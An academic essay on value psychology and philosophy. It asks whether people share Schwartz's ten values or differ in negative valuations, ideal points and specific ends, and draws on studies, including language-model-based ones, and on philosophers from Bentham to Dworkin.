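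A value can influence an act even when the two are only weakly correlated, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Skimina and colleagues describe "value-ambivalent" acts, which some people do because of values on one side of the circle and others because of values on the opposite side. Suppose half the volunteers at a charity want to help strangers and the other half want to impress employers. Volunteering might then correlate with neither universalism nor achievement, although every volunteer is acting on one of them.

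### Whether priorities shift with the audience

The values people express may also depend on whom they are talking to. For *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat histories from 18 people, each history with a different friend, relative, colleague or group. A language model rated how strongly the person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, and the researchers combined the ratings into a profile for each relationship.

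They then tested whether these profiles could identify which relationship a new conversation came from. The odds of a correct match were twice those of guessing. For someone with four chat histories, the match would be right about 40 per cent of the time instead of 25. Before seeing any results, participants had also recorded how they thought their values differed between relationships. Their answers agreed with the system's profiles more often than chance would explain.

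So people do express different values to different audiences, at least in this small group, but it's less clear that they hold different values with different people. A student talks to an adviser about work and to a grandmother about family, so achievement will come up more with the adviser and benevolence more with the grandmother, even if the student's priorities never change. Koo and colleagues accept that topics differ between relationships, and they don't treat any of the profiles as the person's real one.

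### Broad and narrow measures compared

Narrower categories might predict single judgements better than ten broad ones do. The review by Hanel, Foad and Maio supports this for the environment. Self-transcendence includes both "biospheric" values (concern for nature) and "altruistic" values (concern for people), and biospheric values are more strongly associated with pro-environmental attitudes.

Narrow measures, however, predict better partly because their questions closely match what they are used to predict. The review notes that attitudes predict behaviour better when the questions about both match in action, target, context and time. In the extreme case, the two questions are nearly the same. Goren and colleagues give the example of a survey item that says the government is responsible for reducing income differences. If people who agree with it also support aid to the poor, we learn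 little about their values. Narrow measures also don't carry over well to other subjects. Beliefs about limited government are unlikely to predict what someone eats, while broad values might.

In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) compared broad and narrow descriptions of the same individuals. They studied the eight most active commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each new case, they gave the language model GPT-4o five items from a commenter's history and had it predict whether that commenter would find the behaviour acceptable.

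In one version, the researchers described the commenter's history using Schwartz's ten values. In another, a language model described in its own words which values the commenter had preferred over which others, and the researchers grouped these values into 111 clusters. For example, one commenter chose respect for boundaries over social expectations 90 per cent of the time, and another did so 45 per cent of the time. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. A case counts as controversial if fewer than 70 per cent of the forum's users agreed on the verdict.

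| Items given to the model | All cases | Controversial cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| History described by Schwartz's ten values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| History described by open-ended trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 |

The model did fairly well even when given other people's comments, because most verdicts are predictable without knowing anything about the person. In the controversial cases, where individual differences matter more, the ten values did no better than random comments by the same person. The open-ended trade-offs raised the score by almost six points. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that ten values may be too abstract to capture people's different views of social situations.

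The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more categories, because the open-ended version also recorded which value took priority in each conflict. Someone who usually puts honesty first may still put kindness first when a friend is ill, and a record of past conflicts can capture that exception, unlike a list of the values they expressed. The sample is also unusual, since it consists of eight people who each posted well over a thousand verdicts on strangers' quarrels. For the two commenters who hardly ever condemned anyone, the two methods scored almost the same across all cases (73.0 and 73.1).

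## Can one person value negatively what another values positively?

Suppose four colleagues, Piotr, Greta, Omar and Lena, all tell a researcher that novelty isn't important to them. Piotr is indifferent to it. When his bus route changes, he neither minds nor enjoys it. Greta dislikes novelty in itself and would pay to keep the old route even if the new one were just as quick. Omar likes novelty up to a point, but he has changed jobs and moved house this year and wants no more of it. Lena loves new food and new music but can't bear any change to the carol service at Christmas.

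Piotr, Greta, Omar and Lena all give novelty the same low rating, but only Greta always values it negatively. In the additive model, each person has a function that scores options on novelty. As novelty increases, the score stays flat for Piotr, falls for Greta, and rises and then falls for Omar. No single function fits Lena, because how much she values novelty depends on the occasion, so her preferences aren't separable.

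### What the questionnaires can record

Schwartz's survey lets respondents reject a value by rating it −1. He thought this important for comparing cultures, because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another find desirable. Lee, Soutar and Louviere write in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* that respondents give −1 to the value most opposed to their own or, if no value is opposed, give 0 or 1 to the least important one.

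The scale has seven degrees of importance but only one of opposition (−1), so mild distaste and intense hatred get the same rating. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that he put more points on the positive side because respondents in early trials used it more. Averaging can also hide a −1. The stimulation category, which includes novelty, has three items: a varied life, an exciting life and daring. If Greta rates a varied life −1 and the other two items 2, her stimulation score is 1, the same as Piotr's if he rates all three 1.

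Respondents seem to use −1 rarely. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) analysed the answers of 327 British psychology students to the 57-item survey, and none chose −1 for any item. Psychology students may be unusually tolerant, but other published figures also limit how common the rating can be. Spicer's teaching handout, *Factor Analysis*, gives averages and standard deviations for 209 people on the same scale. "A varied life", which the survey explains as one filled with challenge, novelty and change, had an average of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 1.65, so at most 13 of the 209 people can have chosen −1. "Social power" had an average of 2.97 and a standard deviation of 2.44, which allows up to 57. The true numbers may be far lower, but the upper limit is higher for rejecting power than for rejecting novelty.

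This is weak evidence that people rarely disvalue anything on the list. Schwartz and Bardi note that ratings usually run from somewhat important to very important because people see values as desirable, and Schwartz chose the items partly because people in many cultures recognise them as values. The wording of the negative rating, "opposed to my values", also matters. Greta hates surprises but doesn't think they are wrong, so she might well rate novelty 0 (not important) instead.

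The response scale of Schwartz's other main instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, has no negative side. The questionnaire describes people and asks respondents how much each one is like them. In the European Social Survey's version, the possible answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", according to GESIS, a German social science institute. One portrait is of somebody who "likes surprises and is always looking for new things to do". Across 29 countries, the average answer to this portrait was close to "somewhat like me". Both Piotr and Greta could truthfully answer "not like me at all". *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a new version of the questionnaire that has the same response scale and therefore the same limitation.

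Greta can express her dislike only indirectly on this questionnaire, for example by agreeing that she is like someone who follows family customs. A researcher might then conclude that she cares about tradition.

Researchers can also measure liking separately from importance, as *Does Spontaneous Favorability to Power (vs. Universalism) Values Predict Spontaneous Prejudice* does for power and universalism. To measure liking, people sort value words alongside positive and negative adjectives. To measure importance, they sort them alongside words such as "essential" and "secondary". But these tests compare power with universalism, so a person who favours universalism may still like power. A test of novelty would need a neutral point between liking and disliking to identify Greta.

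### Negative scores that don't mean dislike

Researchers often report negative scores for values that people like. They centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating, so any value a person rates below that average gets a negative score.

Suppose the portrait answers run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Nadia averages 4 (somewhat like me) on the two stimulation portraits and 4.6 over the whole questionnaire, so her centred score for stimulation is 4 − 4.6 = −0.6. Viktor averages 2 (not like me) on stimulation and 1.5 overall, so his centred score is +0.5. Nadia's score is negative and Viktor's is positive, although by their own accounts Nadia is the one who likes novelty. Anyone who doesn't rate all the values equally must have at least one negative centred score, even if they rate every value highly.

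Forced choices between values produce negative scores for the same reason. Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned members of an online panel in Western Australia to one of two tasks. In the first, 202 people rated Schwartz's values in the usual way, and stimulation averaged 3.29, slightly above the point labelled "important". In the second, 404 people picked the most and least important values from each of several sets. A value's score was the number of times a person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, all divided by how often it appeared. Stimulation averaged −0.09. The two groups probably valued stimulation about equally, and the negative score means only that people picked it as least important slightly more often than as most important.

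Centring can also make a value look more opposed to other things than it is. Borg and Bardi cite a review of 60 studies in which valuing power correlated at −0.57 with the personality trait agreeableness when researchers used centred ratings, but at −0.25 when they used raw ratings. Evidence that someone values a thing negatively therefore has to come from ratings or choices with a meaningful zero.

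### Avoiding novelty for the sake of something else

Schwartz's theory can explain why Greta avoids novelty without supposing that she dislikes it. Schwartz (2023) argues in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that pursuing novelty and change tends to undermine long-standing customs. People who value stimulation are more ready to adopt innovations such as the internet, and people who value security, tradition and conformity are less ready. He attributes this difference to the trade-off among these values. On this account, Greta may like novelty a little but care more about the things it threatens.

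Suppose a job in a new town scores 1 on novelty and 0.4 on security, while Greta's present job scores 0 and 1. If she gives novelty a weight of 0.2 and security 0.8, the new job totals 0.52 and the present one 0.8, so she stays, even though novelty counts in the new job's favour. She would also stay if her weight on novelty were −0.2. We can't tell from her choice which weight is right, and the same is true of most such choices, because new things usually put security or custom at risk.

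To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary novelty while holding everything else fixed, which is difficult. For example, someone who declines a new dish may only be avoiding the risk that it tastes bad. Letting people try the dish first would remove that risk, but then the dish would no longer be new.

A better test might use the background picture on Greta's phone. She rates a large set of pictures and keeps those she finds equally attractive. The phone can then show either the same picture every day or a different one each morning. Neither option involves risk or breaks a custom. If she gives novelty even a small positive weight, she should choose the changing pictures. If she is indifferent to novelty, like Piotr, she shouldn't care which option she gets. If she would pay to stop the changes, she probably dislikes novelty itself, at least in this small form.

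Surveys offer less direct evidence. If people who score low on stimulation, the value concerned with novelty, mostly cared a great deal about security and tradition, stimulation should have strong negative correlations with both. In a German sample of 2,958 people, GESIS estimates the correlations at −0.36 with tradition and −0.19 with security, after allowing for noise in the answers. Together the two values account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in stimulation. In another dataset that GESIS describes, the correlation between stimulation and tradition is just −0.07.

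So plenty of people care little for novelty without caring unusually much about tradition or security. That counts against the strongest version of Schwartz's explanation, but it doesn't show that these people dislike novelty, since many may be like Piotr. Even an ordinary concern for security will lead someone who gives novelty very little weight to avoid it. Some people also rate everything highly, which makes opposed values look less opposed in raw scores.

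### Goals that most people avoid

The opposite of a value may be something people avoid, rather than another value. In *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?*, Wilkowski and colleagues had 504 undergraduates and 257 online participants rate how committed they were to approaching or avoiding many goals, named by English words. Unlike Schwartz's scales, this one lets people record that they actively avoid something. The researchers found that "vices", goals that the average person is committed to avoiding, fell into three groups: elitism, rebellion and disrepute.

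They then mapped the goals by how people's ratings of them went together, much as Schwartz had mapped values. Elitism was opposite inclusiveness, rebellion was opposite tradition, and disrepute was opposite prominence. Two further studies, with 280 undergraduates and 261 online participants, included Schwartz's own values. Their opposites were again vices, and not the values that lie across from them on his circle:

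| Schwartz's value or group | Opposite on his circle | Opposite when the map includes vices |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Power and achievement | Elitism |
| Tradition | Self-direction and stimulation | Rebellion |
| Self-enhancement | Universalism and benevolence | Disrepute |

If tradition's opposite is rebellion rather than novelty, someone can love both old customs and new experiences, as Lena does, and someone who avoids novelty need not be devoted to tradition. Some of the opposition between values, though, probably comes from what the words mean. For example, elitism is close to a desire for inequality, so people committed to equality could hardly be committed to elitism too.

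The study is stronger evidence that people disvalue some things than that they disagree about which things to disvalue. A vice, by definition, is something most people avoid, so two people who both avoid elitism agree about it. Disagreement requires some people to pursue what others avoid. *Research finds both conservatives and liberals endorse 'values' and 'vices'* (2023), a University of Wyoming press release, describes five later studies by a team led by Wilkowski, with 1,588 participants. Conservatism correlated with endorsing both tradition and elitism, and liberalism with endorsing both inclusiveness and rebellion.

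Elitism could be associated with conservatism even if every conservative avoided it, as long as conservatives avoided it less firmly than liberals did. The association therefore doesn't establish the press release's claim that both sides endorse some vices. To find out whether some people value elitism positively and others negatively, researchers would have to count how many people on each side are committed to approaching it and how many to avoiding it. The same count for novelty would be the most direct evidence of whether people like Greta are common.

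### When more of a good is worse

Omar's attitude fits a model that the American psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. In an ideal-point model, each person has a favourite amount of something, the ideal point, and likes an option less the further it is from that amount in either direction. If $x$ is the number of new things a person does in a month and $a$ is their ideal, a simple version is

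$$u(x) = -|x - a|$$

Suppose Omar's ideal is 3 new things a month and his neighbour Rosa's is 8. Going from 1 new thing to 2 brings both of them 1 closer to their ideal. Going from 5 to 6 brings Rosa 1 closer to hers but takes Omar 1 further from his. If a researcher offered them only options from 0 to 3, they would rank them identically. If the options ran from 3 to 8, their rankings would be exactly opposite, even though neither person's ideal had changed.

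Whether Omar values novelty negatively therefore depends on how much he already has. Greta's ideal is 0, so she wants less novelty at every level, and she differs from Omar in degree. Ratings of importance don't measure ideals. Omar might rate novelty as very important because he suffers when he gets too little or too much.

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity and art, suggested why people's liking for novelty might rise and then fall. He thought that new, complex or surprising things raise a person's arousal, and that two systems in the brain respond to it. A reward system responds to low levels of arousal. An aversion system starts to respond only at higher levels, but eventually outweighs the reward system. Pleasure is the difference between the two responses, so as novelty increases, pleasure rises to a peak and then falls below zero. This curve is often called an inverted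 U. It implies that too much novelty is unpleasant, not just worthless. Later experiments have given the theory mixed support.

If Berlyne was right, Omar and Rosa could both like moderate arousal and differ only in how much novelty they need to reach it. A defender of shared categories could then say that both value being comfortably stimulated. That is plausible for Omar and Rosa but less so for Greta, who would be comfortably stimulated only when nothing new happened.

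Researchers have also applied Coombs's model, called unfolding, to ratings of values. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* reports an unfolding analysis of five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. The analysis puts people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. Borg and Bardi explain that the distances come from subtracting each rating from the highest possible rating. Someone far from stimulation on the map gave it a low rating, but the distance can't show whether they dislike it. So such a map doesn't measure how much novelty Omar or Greta would like best.

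### Rejecting pleasure, and rejecting some pleasures

Greta's dislike of novelty is a matter of taste, but people can also reject a supposed good on principle. The usual example in philosophy is pleasure. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a "principle of asceticism", the reverse of his own principle of utility. People who follow it approve of actions insofar as they reduce happiness and disapprove of them insofar as they increase it. In the additive model, a consistent ascetic would give pleasure a negative weight.

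Bentham doubted that anyone could follow this principle consistently. He thought asceticism began when people noticed that certain pleasures, in certain circumstances, lead to greater pains, and then turned against pleasure in general. He thought religious ascetics acted from fear of punishment after death. He also noted that people who saw merit in making themselves miserable saw none in making others miserable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates claims that the pleasures of food, drink and sex seem bad only because they result in pain and deprive people of later pleasures.

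Bentham and Plato explain the rejection of pleasure in the same way that Schwartz explains the avoidance of novelty, by appealing to something else the person wants. That explanation works better for a man who gives up drink to protect his liver than for a monk who finds comfort degrading and would refuse a soft bed even if he were certain that it would do no harm in this life or the next. Bentham's point about consistency doesn't rule out such a monk, because he may disvalue bodily pleasure while enjoying music, or disvalue it for himself but not for his guests.

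According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the English philosopher G. E. Moore suggested testing cases like this by asking whether a thing would be good if it existed "in absolute isolation". Greta would imagine a new experience without any danger, effort or loss of custom, and ask whether it still seems bad. The phone pictures are a practical version of this test.

But isolating a thing can remove what makes it bad. Lena doesn't think new music is bad in itself, and objects to it only at the carol service. Moore recognised this problem, since he held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he counted the enjoyment of cruelty as a great evil, though he allowed that pleasure might have a little value by itself. The torturer's pleasure can therefore make a cruel act worse, not just fail to make it better.

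W. D. Ross stated the conditions more precisely in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued that pleasure is good unless the person doesn't deserve it or it expresses a bad disposition, such as malice. He also compared two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought the first world was clearly better. If he was right, the worth of a world depends on who has the pleasure as well as how much there is.

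Two people can share a conditional value like this and still disagree about a particular case. For example, two followers of Ross might disagree about a prisoner who is enjoying a film. One thinks he deserves some enjoyment and calls it good, and the other thinks he doesn't and calls it bad. They disagree about what he deserves, but may agree completely about pleasure. Conversely, Lena and her vicar might both say they like new music, even though the vicar would welcome it at the carol service and Lena would hate it. Finer categories would help here, because novelty in worship could then have a negative weight for Lena and novelty in food a positive one.

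### How much one reversed value matters

The formula for the correlation between two people's overall scores can show how much difference a reversed value makes. Suppose two people have the same weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and agree completely about two of the categories. The third is novelty, and one of them wants as much of it as possible while the other wants as little as possible. For novelty, the correlation within the category is −1, and for the other two it is 1. If $s$ is novelty's share of the sum of the squared weights, the formula reduces to

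$$r = 1 - 2s$$

The squared weights add up to 0.38. If novelty has a weight of 0.2, $s$ is 0.04/0.38, and the correlation is 0.79. If novelty has a weight of 0.5, $s$ is 0.25/0.38, and the correlation is −0.32.

The table also gives the correlation when the second person is indifferent to novelty (a weight of 0) and weights everything else the same as the first person. As before, the figures assume that scores in different categories are uncorrelated.

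| First person's weight on novelty | Second person wants it too | Second person is indifferent | Second person wants less of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.32 |

When novelty matters little to two people, they remain fairly similar even if one likes it as much as the other dislikes it. When it is their heaviest category, this difference tends to make them want opposite things, even though their weights are equal and they agree about everything else. Indifference reduces their similarity much less. If Rosa gives novelty a weight of 0.5, her overall preferences could correlate at 0.58 with those of Piotr, who is indifferent to novelty, and at −0.32 with those of Greta, who dislikes it. The portrait questionnaire could still give Piotr and Greta the same score for novelty.

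A defender of the view that people differ only in weights can reply that Greta gives a weight of 0.5 to familiarity and nothing to novelty, rather than 0.5 to novelty with the scores reversed. If an option's familiarity is 1 minus its novelty, the two descriptions rank all options in the same way. Greta and Rosa then share a list of values and differ only in their weights. But the list must now include an opposite for anything that someone dislikes, unless weights can be negative. It also no longer follows that everyone wants at least a little of everything on the list, which was much of the appeal of calling the values shared.

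Frankena could still say that Greta, like someone indifferent to beauty, is missing something good, and she might come to agree. Until she does, knowing that she dislikes surprises would be more useful to anyone choosing a present for her.

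## Is a difference over specifics a difference in values or only in means?

Greta and Rosa want opposite things from novelty itself, but most differences within a category look milder. Suppose Clara plays the piano for four hours a day, Tom spends every free week climbing in the Alps, and both rate achievement 6 out of 7. Someone who thinks they share a value can say that both want to do something difficult well and differ only in how they do it, just as two people who want to keep warm don't have different values because one lights a stove and the other puts on a coat. Clara grew up with a piano and Tom grew up near cliffs. If they had swapped childhoods and talents, each might now be doing what the other does.

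This reply to the objection explains well why Clara can admire Tom's climbing without wanting to climb, and why people who lose one pursuit to an injury often devote themselves to another. But it works only if climbing is a means to achievement in the way that a coat is a means to warmth, and that may be the wrong comparison.

### Means, parts and labels

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes means that cause an end, such as a cloak against the cold or a drug for pain, from things that are themselves all or part of the end. A slow movement, for example, is part of a sonata, not a cause of it. Similarly, if achievement in Clara's life consists in playing well, then playing well is itself the achievement rather than a way to produce it.

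Tom, by contrast, may love climbing for itself and may never have wanted achievement as such. If so, "achievement" is only a questionnaire's label for what he does want.

A substitution test helps to tell these cases apart. The test is whether the person would accept an equal amount of achievement in another form without feeling any loss. The amounts have to be equal by some outside measure, such as difficulty or rank among the people who do it, because Clara could always judge the climb to be a smaller achievement. Pay, company and enjoyment have to stay equal too, or she may refuse because of them. If she does refuse, it helps to ask whether she would still want to play if playing were no achievement, for instance because a pill let anyone play as well as she does.

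| What playing is to Clara | Would an equal achievement of another kind do? | Would she still want to play if it were no achievement? |
|---|---|---|
| A means to achievement | Yes | No |
| A part of achievement, or what she takes achievement to be | Only if it fits her idea of achieving something | No |
| An end in itself, which others label "achievement" | No | Yes |

Real answers will often be mixed, since Clara can love the piano and also enjoy being better at it than other people.

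Clara's reason for playing affects how someone could argue with her. Schmidtz (2008) says in *Choosing Ends* that we criticise a means by asking whether it really helps to secure the further end, and a part by asking whether it really constitutes that end. Neither question applies to something a person wants only for its own sake. If Clara plays in order to excel, a teacher could talk her out of it by convincing her that she never will. If Tom climbs only for the sake of climbing, he could agree that he will never be good at it and still carry on.

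Factual beliefs matter for the same reason. The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who wants to give their sister penicillin for pneumonia, but would fight just as hard to keep it from her if they believed it would harm her. If Clara and Tom differed only over means, they would agree about who should play and who should climb once they both knew all the facts, including their own talents, and neither would mind being told to swap.

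People can get their own answers wrong. In *Means and Ends*, Gloor (2015) points out that people easily mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together. Gloor recommends thought experiments that separate them, such as asking whether it would matter if a rare rodent species that affects nothing else died out. The pill is one such thought experiment, but Clara has never lived in a world with that pill, so she may be guessing. Her behavior after breaking a wrist would be better evidence.

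### Settling what a vague end amounts to

Many specifics probably belong in the middle row of the table, because the categories are too vague to act on. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, Hills quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. The cinema listings show what is on and when, but they don't settle whether an entertaining evening is one spent laughing or one spent in suspense. Until the person settles that, they have no specific end to find the means to.

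In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) uses "specification" for the step from a vague end to a more definite one. Richardson distinguishes this from deducing an action from a rule and from looking for means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends people start with can have exceptions. For example, "stand by your friends" might become "stand by your friends unless they ask you to lie in court", and the person who adds the exception still has a version of the same end.

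Specifying an end can take people far from the one they began with. In his review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver describes someone who starts out wanting national security and comes to choose courageous deeds for their own sake. That person has narrowed the end to something they can achieve themselves. Garver also describes someone who wants to be a doctor, learns more about medicine, finds that law school looks better, and so gives up the first end for another.

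Two people can specify the same end differently without either getting a fact wrong. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, explains that how best to specify one end depends partly on a person's other ends. Suppose Maya and Jonas both want to become good musicians. Maya likes solitude and exactness, and decides that a good musician plays Bach as written. Jonas likes company and surprises, and decides that a good musician can play well in a jazz band. They may agree about how many hours each path takes, how many people will listen and how much it pays.

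A defender of category weights might answer that Maya and Jonas specify the end differently because they weight other things differently, such as company and novelty, so two people with the same full profile would specify it alike. That follows only if just one specification fits a person's other ends, and usually several fit about equally well. For example, a choir would give Jonas as much company as a band. His other ends are vague too, so he also has to specify them, and each time he can again choose among several specifications that fit.

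Not everyone accepts that ends are open in this way. *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* (Crifasi, 1998), a reply to Wiggins, proposes that for Aristotle there is a single highest end, and that circumstances affect how, and whether, a person can realise it. If everyone shared such an end, more of the differences between people would be differences in circumstances. But the end would have to be more definite than "achievement" to have that effect.

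It is debatable whether anyone can rationally want something as vague as achievement for its own sake. Spencer (2022) raises the general question in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*. If nobody can, Maya and Jonas must each make "being a good musician" more exact before they can rationally want it for its own sake, and by then they may want different things. They could still share an end that is exact but broad, such as passing any one of forty listed music examinations.

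### Achievement and personal projects

The substitution test gives different results for the same person at different ages. When Clara was seven, her parents offered her the piano or the violin, and either would have suited her. At thirty-seven, she has friends, habits and memories that involve the piano, and she wouldn't swap it for the violin, let alone for the Alps. The defender's story about childhoods may correctly explain how she came to the piano and still be wrong about what she wants now.

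In *First steps in an axiology of goals*, Dorsey (2011) calls such commitments global projects and gives a theory of them. They tie together a long stretch of someone's life through that person's own decisions and actions. Climbing K2 can be a global project, and so can being a philosopher, which has no end point. People don't have to choose their projects deliberately. For example, a man can become a successful accountant without ever planning to.

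A project also changes what other things mean. In Dorsey's example, Roger, an academic, and Sally, a politician, give the same talk at the same university. For Roger it is a natural part of his career and perhaps a high point, but for Sally it is an oddity. An observer who counted talks would record the same specific for both.

Dorsey then asks what could make up for a failed project. Jane wants to be a successful musician. Dorsey thinks that if she ended up with no worthwhile project at all, no quantity of small pleasures would compensate her. But they could compensate someone who already has another worthwhile project. John Buchan, who wrote *The Thirty-Nine Steps*, was also a successful politician. Since he was already a writer, enough small pleasures could have made up for not having the political career.

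This is a problem for numerical weights. If enough small pleasures can make up for a modest project but no amount of them can make up for a slightly bigger one, then either the bigger project is infinitely better or the total worth of small pleasures has an upper limit. Dorsey finds both implausible. He concludes that we can rank lives with different mixtures of projects and pleasures, but can't say how much better one is than another. If he is right, the additive model has no common scale for weighing achievement against pleasure.

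On Dorsey's account, however, one project can make up for another, so a career as a writer might leave Jane just as well off as one in music. The defender of shared values needs this claim, but it is about how well her life goes, which Dorsey separates from what people prefer. He imagines a sickly man who would rather avoid a short, painful treatment than become a successful novelist, and calls that preference a mistake. Jane could accept that writing would be just as good for her and still want music. She needn't be making a mistake, since by hypothesis neither life is better for her.

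It is also not obvious that people start from the category and work down. Garver reports Richardson's argument, against the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that some of our firmest practical judgements are concrete. Garver also quotes Charles Taylor's remark that the good life is good partly because it includes contemplation, rather than contemplation being good because it is part of that life. If climbing is like that for Tom, his 6 for achievement summarizes specific things he already loved, and Clara's 6 summarizes different things.

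The reply is therefore right about some people who value achievement and wrong about others. It is most plausible for achievement as Schwartz defines it, success by society's standards, since someone who mainly wants to be admired may be happy with any field that brings admiration. It is least plausible for people who have given decades to one pursuit. Knowing that Clara and Tom both value achievement wouldn't help anyone console Clara for the loss of her hands.

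### Pleasure and friendship

The case for treating specifics as means is strongest for pleasure. Dorsey takes small satisfactions, such as a lollipop or a drink of water, to be goods whose value adds up, so any pleasure worth 10 is as good as any other worth 10. Someone who wants a treat and finds the shop out of lollipops can buy chocolate instead.

People with different tastes can still value the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* mentions that some people like to dance and others detest it, which seems to give them different reasons. It adds that the difference in desires may not be the ultimate explanation, since perhaps everyone has a reason to do what they would enjoy, and only some people enjoy dancing. Two patients who both want to recover don't disagree if one takes penicillin and the other, who is allergic to it, takes something else.

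Some pleasures are harder to separate from their source. John Stuart Mill thought happiness has parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* connects this with his phrase "experiments in living". If people don't know in advance what the parts of happiness are, they may have to find out by trying things, and they then discover what happiness consists in rather than what causes it. Ines could discover that cooking for friends is part of her happiness. She might then turn down motorbike rides that would feel just as pleasant from minute to minute. Even so, she and Karl have nothing to quarrel about, and she can see why he likes his motorbike.

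The substitution test fails for friendship. Suppose someone offered to replace Clara's oldest friend with a stranger who was just as kind, funny and loyal. She would refuse, and if she accepted, we might doubt that she had been much of a friend. A newcomer to a town, by contrast, may want friends without minding who they turn out to be. As with the piano, people start with a vague end and come to value something particular that they can't replace.

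Yet nobody would conclude that Clara and Tom have different values just because they have different friends. Clara's refusal to swap shows that her friend isn't a means to friendship, but it doesn't put her at odds with Tom. He would refuse to swap his friends too, and she thinks he is right to. So besides applying the swap test, we need to ask whether each person accepts the other's specific as a good instance of the category. Clara and Tom accept each other's friends as friends, and each other's pursuits as achievements.

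People can also fail this second test over friendship. One man may think a true friend would give him an alibi, while another thinks a true friend would tell him to confess. Both value friendship highly, but each would consider the other a bad friend.

### Lists that leave the specifics open

Some philosophers see no problem with a list of goods that leaves much undecided. Objective-list theories of well-being hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. The entries are deliberately broad. If the list included the piano, a life without one would be worse for lacking it, which is absurd. Because the list includes achievement instead, Clara's life and Tom's can both be excellent.

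Writing about Aristotle, Meyer says that an ultimate commitment to what is fine or noble rules some things out but leaves a "space of permissions", a wide range of options, large and small, that the commitment does not rank. Within that space people can pursue many other things for their own sakes. On this view, a category isn't meant to determine the specifics, so its failure to do so isn't a flaw.

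The openness has limits. Dorsey mentions John Rawls's example of a person who devotes their life to counting blades of grass, and allows that a theory of well-being might not count this as a worthwhile project, however much it means to the person. So two people who share a list can disagree about what qualifies for it.

Objective lists are also about what is good for Clara and Tom rather than what they want. Both could benefit from achievement without wanting the same things. Heathwood (2014) doubts that the lists are right even about what is good for people, asking how freedom could in itself improve someone's life if she feels no attraction to it. If that objection succeeds, the specifics matter again. A woman who is drawn to music but to no other accomplishment would benefit from music, and "achievement" would be too broad a name for what is good for her.

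In *The Morality of Freedom*, the Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz argues that the specifics available to people depend on their society, because their larger goals depend on social forms, meaning practices that their society recognises. Anyone who can see can watch birds, but a person can be a birdwatcher only where others treat watching animals as a pastime. For the same reason, Tom couldn't have been a mountaineer in 1600, even if he had walked up a mountain.

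That seems to help the defender of shared values. Tom's ambition would have led him to some other hard pursuit in another century, so his society supplied only the form it took, mountaineering. But these social forms also come with their own standards of achievement. Pianists and their audiences have worked out over generations what makes a performance good, and climbers have done the same for a route. Neither standard applies to the other activity, so there may be no way to say what an "equal amount" of achievement in the other would be. Comparing difficulty or rank gives only a rough answer. If that is right, the substitution test can't give a precise answer for achievement, and a weight on achievement has no precise unit.

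### Justice

Clara's playing doesn't stop Tom from climbing, but Ines and Karl live under one inheritance tax. Her specific excludes his.

People who disagree over a policy may share the same values and only expect different effects from it, like the two voters who disagreed about whether a tax would drive employers away. Many disputes about security are like this. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of whether banning guns would reduce crime. It contrasts this with arguments about female circumcision, which it doesn't regard as factual disputes about how best to treat women fairly.

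Part of the argument about inheritance tax is factual, such as how much money the tax raises and how many firms it breaks up. But suppose Ines and Karl agree on all of that. Ines still thinks large inheritances are unfair to children who receive nothing, and Karl still thinks the state has no business taking what a man leaves to his daughter. Offering Ines an equal amount of justice in Karl's form would make no sense to her, because she doesn't think his form is justice.

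Philosophers describe this situation by distinguishing a concept from its conceptions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, holds that people with different views of justice share a concept of it. They agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception of justice specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Ines and Karl share the concept but hold different conceptions of it.

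The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the distinction to explain what people commit themselves to when they use such words. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind but doesn't mean only those, and his children might one day persuade him that something he had thought fair was unfair. He has asked them to be fair, not to follow his own idea of fairness.

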